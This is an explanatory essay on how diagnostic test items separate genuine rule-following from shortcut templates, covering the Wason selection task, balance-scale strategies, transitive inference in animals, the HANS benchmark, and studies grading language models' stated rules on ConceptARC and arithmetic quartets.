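One explanation of matching is that people don't see that a card is relevant if the rule doesn't mention what is on it. For example, they don't recognise a 7 as "not 3" until they think about it. Evans, Clibbens and Rood (1996) tested this explanation in *The Role of Implicit and Explicit Negation in Conditional Reasoning Bias* by writing the negation on the card. Instead of a K, for instance, a card would read "a letter which is not A". Every card then referred to a letter or number in the rule, so cards no longer stood out because the rule mentioned them.

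Matching disappeared completely, but correct answers did not become more common. Removing a tempting shortcut therefore does not necessarily improve reasoning. Solvers who can no longer use one template may switch to another or guess, and they still have to understand which cards could break the rule.

Stahl and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2008 with well over a thousand people in each condition. Explicit negatives reduced matching by about a third, but a clear effect remained.

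| Index | Ordinary cards | Cards with explicit negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent matching | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Consequent matching | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Logic | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The earlier experiment had only 32 people in its explicit condition. Stahl and colleagues calculated that a study of that size would detect effects as small as the remaining ones only 19% of the time for the letters and 34% of the time for the numbers, so the 1996 experiment probably missed a small effect. Differences between the participants may also have mattered, since one group were nursing students and the other were unsupervised internet volunteers. Explicit negatives did not improve the logic of people's choices in either study, and the logic index went down in the larger one.

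### Rules about what people must do

People do much better when the rule concerns permission or obligation. When told that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many correctly check the person drinking beer and the person who is 16. Psychologists call such rules *deontic*, as opposed to *descriptive* rules, which state how things are. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak attributed the advantage to general knowledge of how permissions work. One principle, that someone who hasn't met a condition may not take the action, leads people directly to the not-q card.

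In 1990 Jackson and Griggs argued that the advantage for one abstract permission rule came from its presentation, because its cards had explicit negatives and the instructions told people to look for violations. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993), in *Evoking the Permission Schema*, pointed out that nobody had presented an arbitrary rule in the same way. They did so with 235 students, comparing a rule about letters on cards with the permission rule "If one is to engage in activity A, then one must fulfil requirement X".

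| Presentation | Permission rule correct | Arbitrary rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Look for violations, explicit negatives | 47% | 5% |
| Look for violations, no explicit negatives | 18% | 8% |
| Test a hypothesis, explicit negatives | 16% | 6% |

Explicit negatives alone can't explain the permission rule's advantage, since they didn't improve performance on the arbitrary rule. But they increased that advantage from 10 points to 42. A further experiment, also without explicit negatives, made it clearer that doing Y did not fulfil requirement X. The permission rule then had a small but reliable advantage, with 22% correct against 6% for the arbitrary rule.

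Kroger and colleagues also discuss a flaw that Jackson and Griggs had noted in their own earlier materials. To remove the explicit negative, Jackson and Griggs had replaced "has not fulfilled precondition P" with "has fulfilled precondition Q". A person who has fulfilled Q may also have fulfilled P, so a solver could reasonably not select that card, but this would count as an error.

### Language models and the deontic advantage

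Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that several language models also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. They describe people's common choice of the true-antecedent and true-consequent cards as matching bias. But when the rule has no negatives, someone trying to verify it would choose the same cards.

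Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used all four forms. They wrote 80 deontic and 80 descriptive problems, with 20 of each form in each set, and tested nine open-weight models. They treated "must" as affirmative and "must not" as negative. An answer was correct only if it contained both required cards and no others.

Every model did better on the deontic rules with every kind of prompt. Abe and colleagues report an advantage of 5.0 to 41.2 points in their text, but their results table includes a 45-point advantage for Qwen3-14B without worked examples.

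Matching gives the correct pair on 25% of the problems in both sets. By the accuracy formula in the previous section, a model that matched equally often on both sets would gain no deontic advantage from matching. Matching could still contribute to the advantage if a model matched more often on descriptive rules, which we can check by looking at how often it chose the falsifying card. The figures below are for prompts without worked examples. In each of the last two columns, the first figure is how often the model chose the falsifying card when the rule mentioned it, and the second is how often the model chose that card when the rule did not mention it.

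| Model | Accuracy, deontic / descriptive | Falsifying card, deontic | Falsifying card, descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 77.5% / 38.8% | 92.5% / 75% | 80% / 5% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 62.5% / 52.5% | 100% / 47.5% | 77.5% / 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% / 40% | 92.5% / 47.5% | 70% / 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% | 95% / 95% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 90% |

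A change of strategy explains gemma-3-27b's results well. On descriptive rules it nearly always missed the falsifying card unless the rule mentioned that card, and on deontic rules it usually found the card either way. Evans's subtraction for the contribution of reasoning gives about 74 points on deontic rules and 6 on descriptive ones. The "must not" rules also guard against another possible shortcut on deontic rules, which is to pick whatever looks like misconduct. A solver who always picked the unfiled document would fail when the rule forbade filing.

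gpt-oss-20b showed the opposite pattern, matching more on the deontic rules, where it was more accurate. It chose the falsifying card 45 points more often when a deontic rule mentioned it, and 5 points less often when a descriptive rule did. Each percentage comes from 40 problems, so these differences amount to 18 answers and two answers. When Abe and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, the model chose the falsifying card on every deontic problem, whether or not the rule mentioned it. Its deontic advantage still grew from 27.5 to 41.2 points, so matching does not explain that advantage.

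Its reasoning about the falsifying card doesn't explain the advantage either. Without worked examples, Evans's subtraction puts the contribution of reasoning at 40 points for deontic rules and 45 for descriptive ones. The number of cards it chose differed more between the two kinds of rule. It chose an average of exactly two cards for each deontic form, while its average for the descriptive forms ranged from 1.6 to 2.35. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one missing or extra card makes the answer wrong.

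Most of gpt-oss-120b's errors on the descriptive problems came from choosing extra cards. It got 30% of these problems wrong, although it always chose the card that made the "if" part true and missed the falsifying card only 5% of the time. So on at least 25% of the problems, it chose both correct cards and added another. Abe and colleagues conclude that models' errors fit matching better than confirmation, but they note an exception for reasoning models on descriptive rules, where the unnecessary cards tended to be ones that the rule did not mention.

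Some of these extra cards may not be errors. One descriptive rule requires that a card without a musical note has no word for a feeling on its opposite side. The answer key requires the cards showing "%" and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models also chose the card showing "Fast". That card has no musical note on its visible side, so if "Sad" could be on the back, the solver needs to check it. The sample prompt that Abe and colleagues print gives the rule and the four visible sides but does not specify what kind of thing is on each side, so it doesn't rule this out. People who know Wason's task would assume that every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other.

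A similar reading could explain why gpt-oss-120b added the false-antecedent card on 40% of the plain descriptive rules. In the sample problem, a spiral must have a primary colour on its opposite side, and one of the cards shows a triangle. If there could be a spiral behind the triangle, that card could break the rule. If the rule instead forbade a primary colour, a spiral behind the triangle would not break it, and the model never added the false-antecedent card on descriptive rules of that form. The reading doesn't explain every pattern, since it also predicts extra cards on the "if not p, then q" form, where this model rarely added any. But the deontic problems describe people and situations, which are harder to misread in this way, so part of the advantage may come from clearer items.

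It is unlikely to explain the advantage of realistic rules in general. Lampinen and colleagues made people and models choose exactly two cards, so neither could add a third card to a correct pair, and realistic rules were still easier. For the reasoning models that Abe and colleagues tested, adding a sentence to the prompt that states what is on each side of the cards would show how much of the difference remains.

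## Test items on which the rule and the template disagree

An investigator who suspects a particular template can test for it with *diagnostic items*, on which the template and the rule give different answers. To find these items, the investigator must describe the template precisely enough to work out its answer to every item. The investigator then sorts the responses by whether they match the rule, the template or neither. Crossing the negations in the card task was one way of doing this. For the pupil who picks the longer decimal as the larger, the pair 3.62 and 3.7 is a diagnostic item.

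Since c is zero on diagnostic items, accuracy equals q for a solver who makes no slips and only ever uses the rule or the template. The responses that match neither help to estimate guessing. Suppose each item has k options, and the solver uses the rule on a share q of the items, uses the template on a share t, and picks at random on the rest. If R, T and N are the shares of responses that match the rule, the template and neither, then

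q = R − N / (k − 2)

t = T − N / (k − 2)

A hypothetical solver's responses to four-option items match the rule 50% of the time, the template 30% and neither 20%. The formulas give q = 0.4 and t = 0.2, so the solver guessed on the remaining 40% of items.

When an item has only two options, every wrong answer matches the template, so the investigator can't distinguish a slip in applying the rule from use of the template. A test made only of decimal pairs in which the longer number is smaller would expose a pupil who always picks the longer number as the larger, but it would give 100% to a pupil who always picks the shorter one. The investigator therefore has to keep some items on which the suspected template gives the right answer.

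### Balance-scale problems

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler used patterns of right and wrong answers to identify how children reason about a balance scale. The scale has pegs at equal distances on both sides of its centre. The experimenter holds the arm still and puts weights on one peg on each side, and the child predicts whether the arm will tip left, tip right or balance. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products.

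Siegler described three simpler strategies. A child may look only at weight, or look at weight and consider distance only when the weights are equal. A more advanced child always considers both but has to guess when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each strategy should produce, assuming that children who guess choose each of the three possible predictions equally often.

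| Problem | Weight only | Distance if weights are equal | Both, guessing in conflicts | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, equal distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unequal weight, equal distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal weight, unequal distance | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more weight goes down | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more distance goes down | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
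| Conflict, arm balances | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 67 | 67 | 100 |

On a test with equal numbers of each problem type, the two middle strategies have the same accuracy, but their patterns of answers are easy to tell apart. A child using the first of the two gets every problem in the fourth row right and every problem in the last two rows wrong. A child who progresses from the first of the two to the second understands the scale better but will do much worse on the fourth row.

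Wrong answers can also help distinguish a child who looks only at weight from one who is merely careless. When the weights are equal and the distances are not, the first child should say that the arm will balance, while the second should sometimes pick the wrong side.

The classification can be wrong if the list of strategies is incomplete. For example, a child might add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. With three weights on the first peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right, the sums are 4 and 6 and the products are 3 and 8, so both methods predict that the right side will go down. If all the conflict problems were like this, the child would appear to be multiplying. A problem with five weights on the first peg on the left and two on the third peg on the right would distinguish the methods, since the sums are 6 and 5 but the products are 5 and 6.

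### Transitive inference in animals

If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol. To test whether animals can make this kind of *transitive inference*, an experimenter can use five arbitrary pictures, A to E. During training, the animal sees only neighbouring pairs and gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then presents pairs the animal has never seen.

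Six pairs are new: AC, AD, AE, BD, BE and CE. An animal that has worked out the order should choose the earlier letter in each. But choosing A always earned food in training and choosing E never did, while B, C and D were each right in one pair and wrong in another. An animal could therefore prefer whichever picture has been right more often. This template gives the correct answer for the five new pairs that contain A or E. It doesn't favor either B or D, so an animal using it should average 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, without any inference. Only BD is informative, because an animal using the template should choose B half the time, while one that has inferred the order should choose B consistently.

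Even a clear preference for B over D is not conclusive. Animals get feedback only on the picture they choose. Because choosing A is always rewarded, an animal will probably soon stop choosing B when A is present, and so will have few failures with B. Choosing between C and D is harder to learn, so the animal will probably choose D wrongly more often. A learner that tracks only its successes and failures with each picture could then come to prefer B to D.

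An experimenter can add many extra trials of D against E, so that choosing D earns food far more often than choosing B. Reward history then favours D, while the inferred order still favours B. This conflict makes the test stronger than the original, in which the template predicted only indifference between the two.

### HANS and the sentences that share words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied the method to natural language inference. They suspected that language models answered "yes, it follows" whenever the second sentence reused material from the first. Their test set, called HANS, targets three versions of this template:

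- *Lexical overlap:* the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. This fails when "The doctor was paid by the actor" is followed by "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence:* any unbroken run of words from the first sentence follows from it. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- *Constituent:* any complete grammatical part of the first sentence follows from it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

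The suspicion came from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that researchers used to train and test such models. Of the training pairs where the lexical overlap template applies, 2,158 fit it and only 261 contradict it, a coincidence rate of 89%. For the two narrower templates, the rate is about 95%. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the first sentence but not the second, so a model could handle them with another template about negation.

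HANS has 10,000 items for each template, and the template gives the correct answer on half of them. McCoy and colleagues generated the items from sentence patterns, choosing nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible. They tested four models trained on MNLI. One was BERT, one of the best language models of the time, which scored 84% on MNLI. The scores below are averages of BERT's results on the five sentence patterns in each half.

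| Template | BERT, template right | BERT, template wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 100% | 16% |

Guessing would give a score of about 50% in both columns. BERT scored far below that when the template was wrong, and the other three models mostly scored close to zero. BERT's performance looks like guessing only when it is averaged over all the items, which gives about 55%.

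BERT did not always follow the templates. It correctly rejected half of the inferences from clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless", and 39% of those in which one of two people joined by "and" acted on the other. But it rejected none of the inferences that swapped subject and object, such as from "The senators mentioned the artist" to "The artist mentioned the senators". Other tests had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues think the training pairs had not taught it how that distinction affects inference.

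HANS items are also harder than MNLI items for people. McCoy and colleagues found that paid participants averaged 76% on HANS, after excluding about half of them for failing simple control questions. People from the same online platform had scored 92% on MNLI. But the HANS participants did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%). Difficulty would lower scores on both kinds of item, as it did for these people, so it doesn't explain why BERT failed on only one.

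When the team added 30,000 items built like HANS to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. They could have learned either the rule or the thirty sentence patterns, so the team withheld some patterns from training and tested the models on those. BERT did well on several, but it scored 0% on items where an active sentence follows from its passive version, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". The passives that remained in the added items were all ones from which the second sentence did *not* follow. This new coincidence had probably taught BERT to answer "no" to every passive.

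HANS is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use it. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT trained in the ordinary way again scored below 10% on the items where each template fails. The best method for making it rely less on the templates raised its overall score from 52% to 65%.

Much larger models do better without any training on MNLI. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. The gap is larger than it looks because HANS has two possible answers and MNLI has three. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 0.64 on HANS and 0.87 on MNLI.

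Min and colleagues also show that a score on a diagnostic set can rise for the wrong reason. They gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made the model answer "no" more often. This corrected some mistaken "yes" answers on HANS but produced new errors on MNLI. Anyone who looked only at HANS could easily conclude that the graphs helped the model understand the sentences.

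### When a rule's wording and its purpose diverge

These tests have an answer key, but everyday rules are less clear-cut. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A blind man who brings in a quiet guide dog breaks the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose, while a woman who brings in a squawking parrot defeats the purpose but follows the wording. People's judgements of such cases depend on both wording and purpose, and earlier research had found that language models gave similar judgements. But the test cases were on the web, so the models might have been repeating published answers.

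Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this explanation in five experiments with 13 models. They paired each posted rule with four cases, which violated both its wording and its purpose, only its wording, only its purpose, or neither. For the first experiment, they wrote new versions of the published cases after the four models' training data had been collected, and gave old and new versions to the models and to 115 people. Both wording and purpose affected every model's judgements, on new cases as well as old ones.

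Nunes and colleagues expected the two sets to produce the same results, but people gave slightly less weight to wording in the new cases, and all four models shifted in the same direction. Nunes and colleagues take this as a sign of real competence, since nobody had published the shift for the models to copy. This is their most persuasive result, although the shift in people was very small.

The new cases are good evidence against memorising but weaker evidence against template matching, because they closely resemble the old ones. For example, a guide dog becomes a service dog, and a naughty monkey becomes a squawking parrot. A solver could look for the banned thing and for words like "noisy" or "squawking", and its answers would still vary with both the rule's wording and its purpose. Ruling this out would take cases that defeat the purpose without any such word, or that include such a word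 without defeating the purpose.

A second experiment tested for one template, a habit of choosing certain numbers on the rating scale. The team reversed the scale for some trials, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree", and also varied the instructions. Wording and purpose still affected the newer models' answers in the expected direction. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.77 or higher in every variation.

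The team also looked for a feature that should affect people but not a competent model. People who have to answer within four seconds give more weight to purpose, and people who have to wait 15 seconds before answering give more weight to wording. When a model replies with a single number, telling it about the time limit doesn't change how long it computes. Its answers should therefore stay the same if it applies the concept, but shift as people's do if it repeats the published pattern.

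The results don't clearly favour either explanation. Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were unaffected by the time limit, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted their judgments as people do. The other four fit neither prediction. Claude 3 Opus, for example, gave more weight to wording after a delay, as people do, but unlike people it was also more likely to condemn cases that violated only the rule's purpose. Nunes and colleagues read the results as evidence against pure memorisation, which seems right. Nor is a human-like shift good evidence for memorisation, because the prompts asked the models to act as study participants, and a model might reasonably imitate a hurried person.

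### Crossing two rules with two situations

*Which Differences Matter?* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) groups diagnostic items into quartets. Each item gives the solver an arithmetic rule and a state, which is the set of numbers the rule applies to. A quartet combines two rules with two states, chosen so that changing either the rule or the state changes the correct answer. In the quartet below, taken from the paper, the solver must say whether the result is greater than 0.

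| Rule | x = 0, y = −8, z = 0 | x = 0, y = 6, z = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| xy + max(y, z) | 0, so no | 6, so yes |
| xy − (y − z) | 8, so yes | −16, so no |

If the correct answers are a and b in the first row, they are b and a in the second. A solver that ignores the rule and always gives the same answer to the same state will give one answer to both items in a column. The correct answers in each column differ, so the solver gets at most one item per column right. It therefore gets at most two of the four items right and can never complete a quartet. The same is true of a solver that ignores the state, because it gives one answer to both items in a row and the correct answers in each row also differ.

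The design also rules out a solver that uses both the rule and the state but only scores them separately and adds the scores. Suppose it assigns a number u to each rule and v to each state, and answers "yes" when their sum is positive. The solver gets the quartet above right only if u₁ + v₂ and u₂ + v₁ are both positive, which means all four numbers add up to more than 0. But u₁ + v₁ and u₂ + v₂ must also both be 0 or less, which means the same four numbers add up to 0 or less, so no choice of numbers gets all four items right.

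A solver that ignores the rule but answers partly at random can still get a quartet right by chance. If it says "yes" to a given state with probability p, independently each time, it gets both items in that state's column right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. It therefore gets all four items right with probability at most 1/16.

Lai and colleagues tested a small Qwen model before and after training it on other arithmetic rules. The tasks included yes-or-no questions, ratings and choices among up to eight records.

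| Solver | Items correct | Whole quartets correct |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ignores the rule | 40.32% | 0% |
| Qwen before training | 33.81% | 0.52% |
| Qwen after training | 53.13% | 13.19% |

The first row shows a baseline that gives the most common answer for each state among the training rules. It gets more items right than the untrained model, so it would appear to reason better if we measured only item accuracy.

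### What a low quartet score means

Lai and colleagues warn against reading the drop from 53.13% to 13.19% as evidence that the trained model rarely follows the rule, because ordinary errors on single items also make fully correct quartets rare. A solver with an independent 53.13% chance of getting each item right would complete 0.5313⁴, or 8%, of the quartets. The trained model did somewhat better, at 13.19%.

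Part of the difference is because some tasks were easier than others. The trained model got 75% of the yes-or-no items right and 42% to 49% of the items in each of the other three tasks. Raising each task's accuracy to the fourth power and averaging the results gives 11%.

In their own, more careful calibration, the team shuffled the model's answers between quartets, swapping them only between items with the same task, number of options, position in the quartet and correct answer. This preserves accuracy on each kind of item but breaks any connection between the four answers in a quartet. Over 1,000 shuffles, an average of 12.21% of quartets were correct, and 95% of the results were between 10.07% and 14.41%. The observed 13.19% is inside that range, so the overall quartet score gives no sign that the model's errors combine in an unusual way. The score still shows that the model seldom gets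 all four answers right, which matters to anyone who needs it to apply a rule reliably.

A more direct test of whether a solver ignores the rule is to change only the rule and see whether the answer changes. In an initial batch of quartets, the untrained model kept the same answer in 76% of such pairs, although the correct answer had changed. One trained version did so in 35%, but got both answers right in only 36%. In the remaining pairs, it changed its answer but got at least one wrong.

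### Gains from training on similar rules

Lai and colleagues also tested whether the trained model had learned to apply any rule stated in the question or only the rules it was trained on. For each new rule, they found the nearest training rule, meaning the one that agreed with it on the most possible inputs. They then divided ordinary questions, with randomly drawn numbers, by whether the nearest training rule gave the correct answer. The questions where it gave a wrong answer are diagnostic, because a model that used that rule as a template would get them wrong.

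| Training rules | Nearest rule gives the correct answer | Nearest rule gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 40.83% to 70.93% (+30.09 points) | 34.49% to 32.07% (−2.43 points) |
| Second set | 42.49% to 70.74% (+28.25 points) | 31.10% to 43.72% (+12.62 points) |

With the first set, accuracy rose by about 16 points, and all of that gain came from questions on which the nearest training rule already gave the correct answer. These results are no evidence that the model had become better at following unfamiliar rules, although someone who saw only the overall gain would probably conclude that it had. With the second set, about 5 of the 22 points came from questions on which the nearest rule was wrong, so copying that rule can't account for the whole gain. Some other training rule may still have given the right answer to those questions.

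The two sets had only eight rules each, and it isn't clear why their results differ so much. The model also hadn't fully mastered the rules it was trained on. When it applied them to new numbers, it got 75% of ordinary questions and 36% of quartets right. Its failures on unfamiliar rules may therefore come partly from weak arithmetic.

### Unnamed templates and harder items

An investigator may overlook a strategy that subjects could be using, and changing an item to make it diagnostic may change other things too. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts a long dispute about babies in which both problems arose. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. A second puppet pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded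 that infants prefer those who help others. They had already run control experiments to test some simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and found no clear preference.

In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped but did not bounce after being hindered. When they varied which scene included the bouncing, infants tended to choose the puppet from that scene. When the climber bounced in both scenes, infants chose each puppet about equally often. In 2015 Hamlin replied that the new scenes differed from the originals in other subtle ways, which might have kept infants from seeing that the climber was trying to reach the top. A repetition of the original study by 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper. Bouncing may therefore not be the explanation either, because infants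 may have no general preference for the helper.

Altering test items can also change how often a solver favours one answer. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 28.2 points when researchers deleted the nouns from MNLI sentences. The model also began to favour one answer, which it gave to 65% of the altered items, whereas its most common answer had previously accounted for 38%. Correcting for this bias reduced the fall to 20.9 points, so about a quarter of the apparent loss came from the change in how the model distributed its answers.

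One safeguard is to also test a change of similar size that does not alter the correct answer. Lai and colleagues rewrote their arithmetic rules in words such as "difference" and "minimum" without changing their meaning. On yes-or-no questions, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 70% to 51%, close to chance, while the trained model's fell only from 78% to 74%. If the researchers had changed the rule and its notation together, they could not have told how much of the untrained model's failure was due to the notation.

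## Scoring the rule a solver states

A stated rule can help to explain a wrong answer, as well as reveal strategies that an investigator has not thought to test for. *BDH-CQ* (2026) points out that in the coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a correct rule applied incompletely can look exactly like a narrower rule applied completely.

The investigator asks for the rule and the answer in one reply and grades them separately. An *intended* rule expresses the concept the designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the examples the solver saw but relies on some other pattern. An *incorrect* rule fails on at least one of those examples.

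| Stated rule | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The solver found the concept and applied it | The solver found the concept but misread the item, slipped or used the wrong format |
| Unintended | The solver's rule happens to agree with the intended one on this item | The two rules disagree on this item |
| Incorrect | The solver was lucky, worded its rule badly, or had a faulty rule that works here | The solver found no rule that fits |

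Accuracy counts everything in the "answer right" column as a success. If A is the accuracy and I is the share of items on which the solver states the intended rule, then

I − A = P(intended rule, wrong answer) − P(any other rule, right answer)

If a solver gives more right answers with unintended rules than wrong answers with the intended rule, accuracy overstates how often it found the concept, and if it gives fewer, accuracy understates it. This assumes that the stated rule reflects how the solver reached its answer.

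### Sorting shapes by colour code

Grading a stated rule requires knowing the rule the designers intended. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) notes that ARC-style collections generally provide the correct outputs but not the rules behind them. ConceptARC is an exception because its designers supplied the rules. It has 480 fairly easy puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few demonstrations, each a grid before and after a change, and a test grid that the solver must change in the same way.

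In a study first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026, Beger and colleagues gave these puzzles to three AI models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits from 0 to 9, with one digit for each colour. In the image version, the models saw pictures. In both versions, the models had to give a rule in words and an output grid in digits. The human results used for comparison came from an earlier online study in which participants saw pictures, drew the output and described their rule.

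In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. Claude stated this rule when it worked from the digits. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and removing the first two. This fits the demonstrations but differs from the intended rule, so the researchers graded it as unintended. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which is incorrect because it does not fit every demonstration.

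An invented grid shows how sorting by colour code can give the same result as a rule based on position. Suppose three shapes of equal size are red (2) at the top, cyan (8) in the middle and green (3) at the bottom. The order by code is red, green, cyan, so removing the first two leaves the cyan shape in the middle, as intended. If the cyan and green shapes swap places, the intended rule leaves the green one, now in the middle, but Gemini's rule still leaves the cyan one. The codes are arbitrary, so the designers could have used 1 for cyan.

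In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule led to a wrong answer. In another, where the solver should pick the colour in the middle, Claude got the right answer by picking the second smallest of the digits that occurred least often.

Such coincidences are more common than they may seem, because a solver can try many patterns on very few demonstrations. If colour codes were random, the middle of three equal shapes would have the highest code a third of the time, so the pattern would fit three demonstrations with probability 1/27. A solver that checked 20 independent patterns with the same odds would find at least one that fits with probability 1 − (26/27)²⁰, or 53%. With six demonstrations, the figure would be under 3%.

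### Right answers from other rules

At medium reasoning effort, and able to write and run short Python programs, o3 got 75.6% of the text puzzles right. People got 73% right. The table shows how o3's rules and answers combined, with counts calculated from the percentages Beger and colleagues report.

| o3's stated rule | Text, right | Text, wrong | Images, right | Images, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
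| Intended | 264 | 11 | 98 | 94 |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 | 27 | 62 |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 15 | 156 |
| Missing or unclear | 0 | 3 | 0 | 28 |

In the text setting, 99 of the 363 right answers (27%) came with an unintended or incorrect rule. o3's answer was right 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. If o3 applied the unintended rules without slips, they gave the same output as the intended rules on 55% of the test grids where it stated them. Even incorrect rules came with a right answer in 35% of cases, probably because a rule can fail on one demonstration and still work on the test grid.

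Only about 7% of people's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. This is a minimum, because the researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19% of people's right answers, where participants gave no usable rule or described it too unclearly to judge. Leaving these answers out raises the figure to 9%. If all of their rules were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, since people who give vague descriptions presumably often have the right idea, but the true gap could be much smaller than the 20 percentage points between 27% and 7%.

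The earlier study also kept no rules from people whose answers were wrong, so we know only that people stated the intended rule on at least 54% of all attempts (74% of the 73% they got right). The true share could be much higher. o3 stated the intended rule on 57% of the text puzzles. The data therefore let us compare people and o3 when their answers are right, but not how often they find the concept overall.

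Counting intended rules across all 480 puzzles also changes how the models compare with each other.

| Model, with Python | Text: right answers | Text: intended rules | Images: right answers | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

In text, o3 is 20 points more accurate than Claude, but the two state the intended rule equally often. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can substantially overestimate competence when models work from text. That fits o3 and Gemini, but not Claude. About 19% of Claude's right answers came without a statement of the intended rule, but it also stated the intended rule on 64 puzzles it got wrong. Some of those errors were only in format, since accepting grids in other layouts raises its accuracy to 59.2%.

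Grading rules doesn't always change the conclusions this much. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that on two sets of image tasks, the models that stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. But this comparison between models doesn't show how many of any one model's right answers came with a wrong rule.

### Wrong answers from the intended rule

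With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they gave the right answer. For o3 the difference was 10.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 16. The difference was larger without Python, when o3 got 5.6% of the image puzzles right but stated the intended rule for about 30%.

Misreading the images seems to explain much of this. The researchers found that the model had misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused colours in 49% of o3's image replies, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. A model that removes the correct two objects from a grid it has misread by one row gets no credit, because the output must match the answer key in every cell.

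When o3 was given images instead of text, its accuracy fell by 46 points, but its share of intended rules fell by only 17. Someone who saw only the accuracy would infer a larger loss of reasoning ability than someone who also saw the rules. A person who wants a model to edit pictures needs correct outputs, but a researcher who wants to know whether it can recognise a concept will learn more from the rules.

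### How far to trust the labels

A program cannot check a rule stated in words against an answer key, as it can an output grid. One member of the team graded each rule, a second reviewed the grade, and the whole team discussed doubtful cases. Four annotators also graded 192 rules independently. Any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70. That is good for a judgement of this kind, but it means that two annotators would disagree on about one rule in seven. Annotators could also often tell whether a person or a model wrote a rule, since many of the human rules began with remarks such as "Press the Copy button". An annotator who expected people to think in terms of the intended concepts might have read the human rules more generously.

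Models also change their rules from one attempt to the next. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the text puzzles. The overall share of each label was stable, but only 54% to 56% of the puzzles got the same label in all three runs. For o3, two runs agreed 68% of the time. They would have agreed about 47% of the time by chance if every puzzle had the same odds of each label. So the label depends partly on the puzzle, and some of the variation must come from the annotators, but a single unintended rule is weak evidence of what the model would do on another attempt at the same puzzle.

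### Many rules fit the same examples

A more fundamental problem with calling a rule unintended is that more than one rule fits any finite set of examples. A nine-cell test grid with ten possible colours has a billion possible outputs. For each one, some rule fits all the demonstrations and produces that output, even if only by treating the test grid as a special case.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and people first examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later. Goodman argued that the date in the definition doesn't make "grue" artificial, because which words need a date to define them depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Someone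 who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

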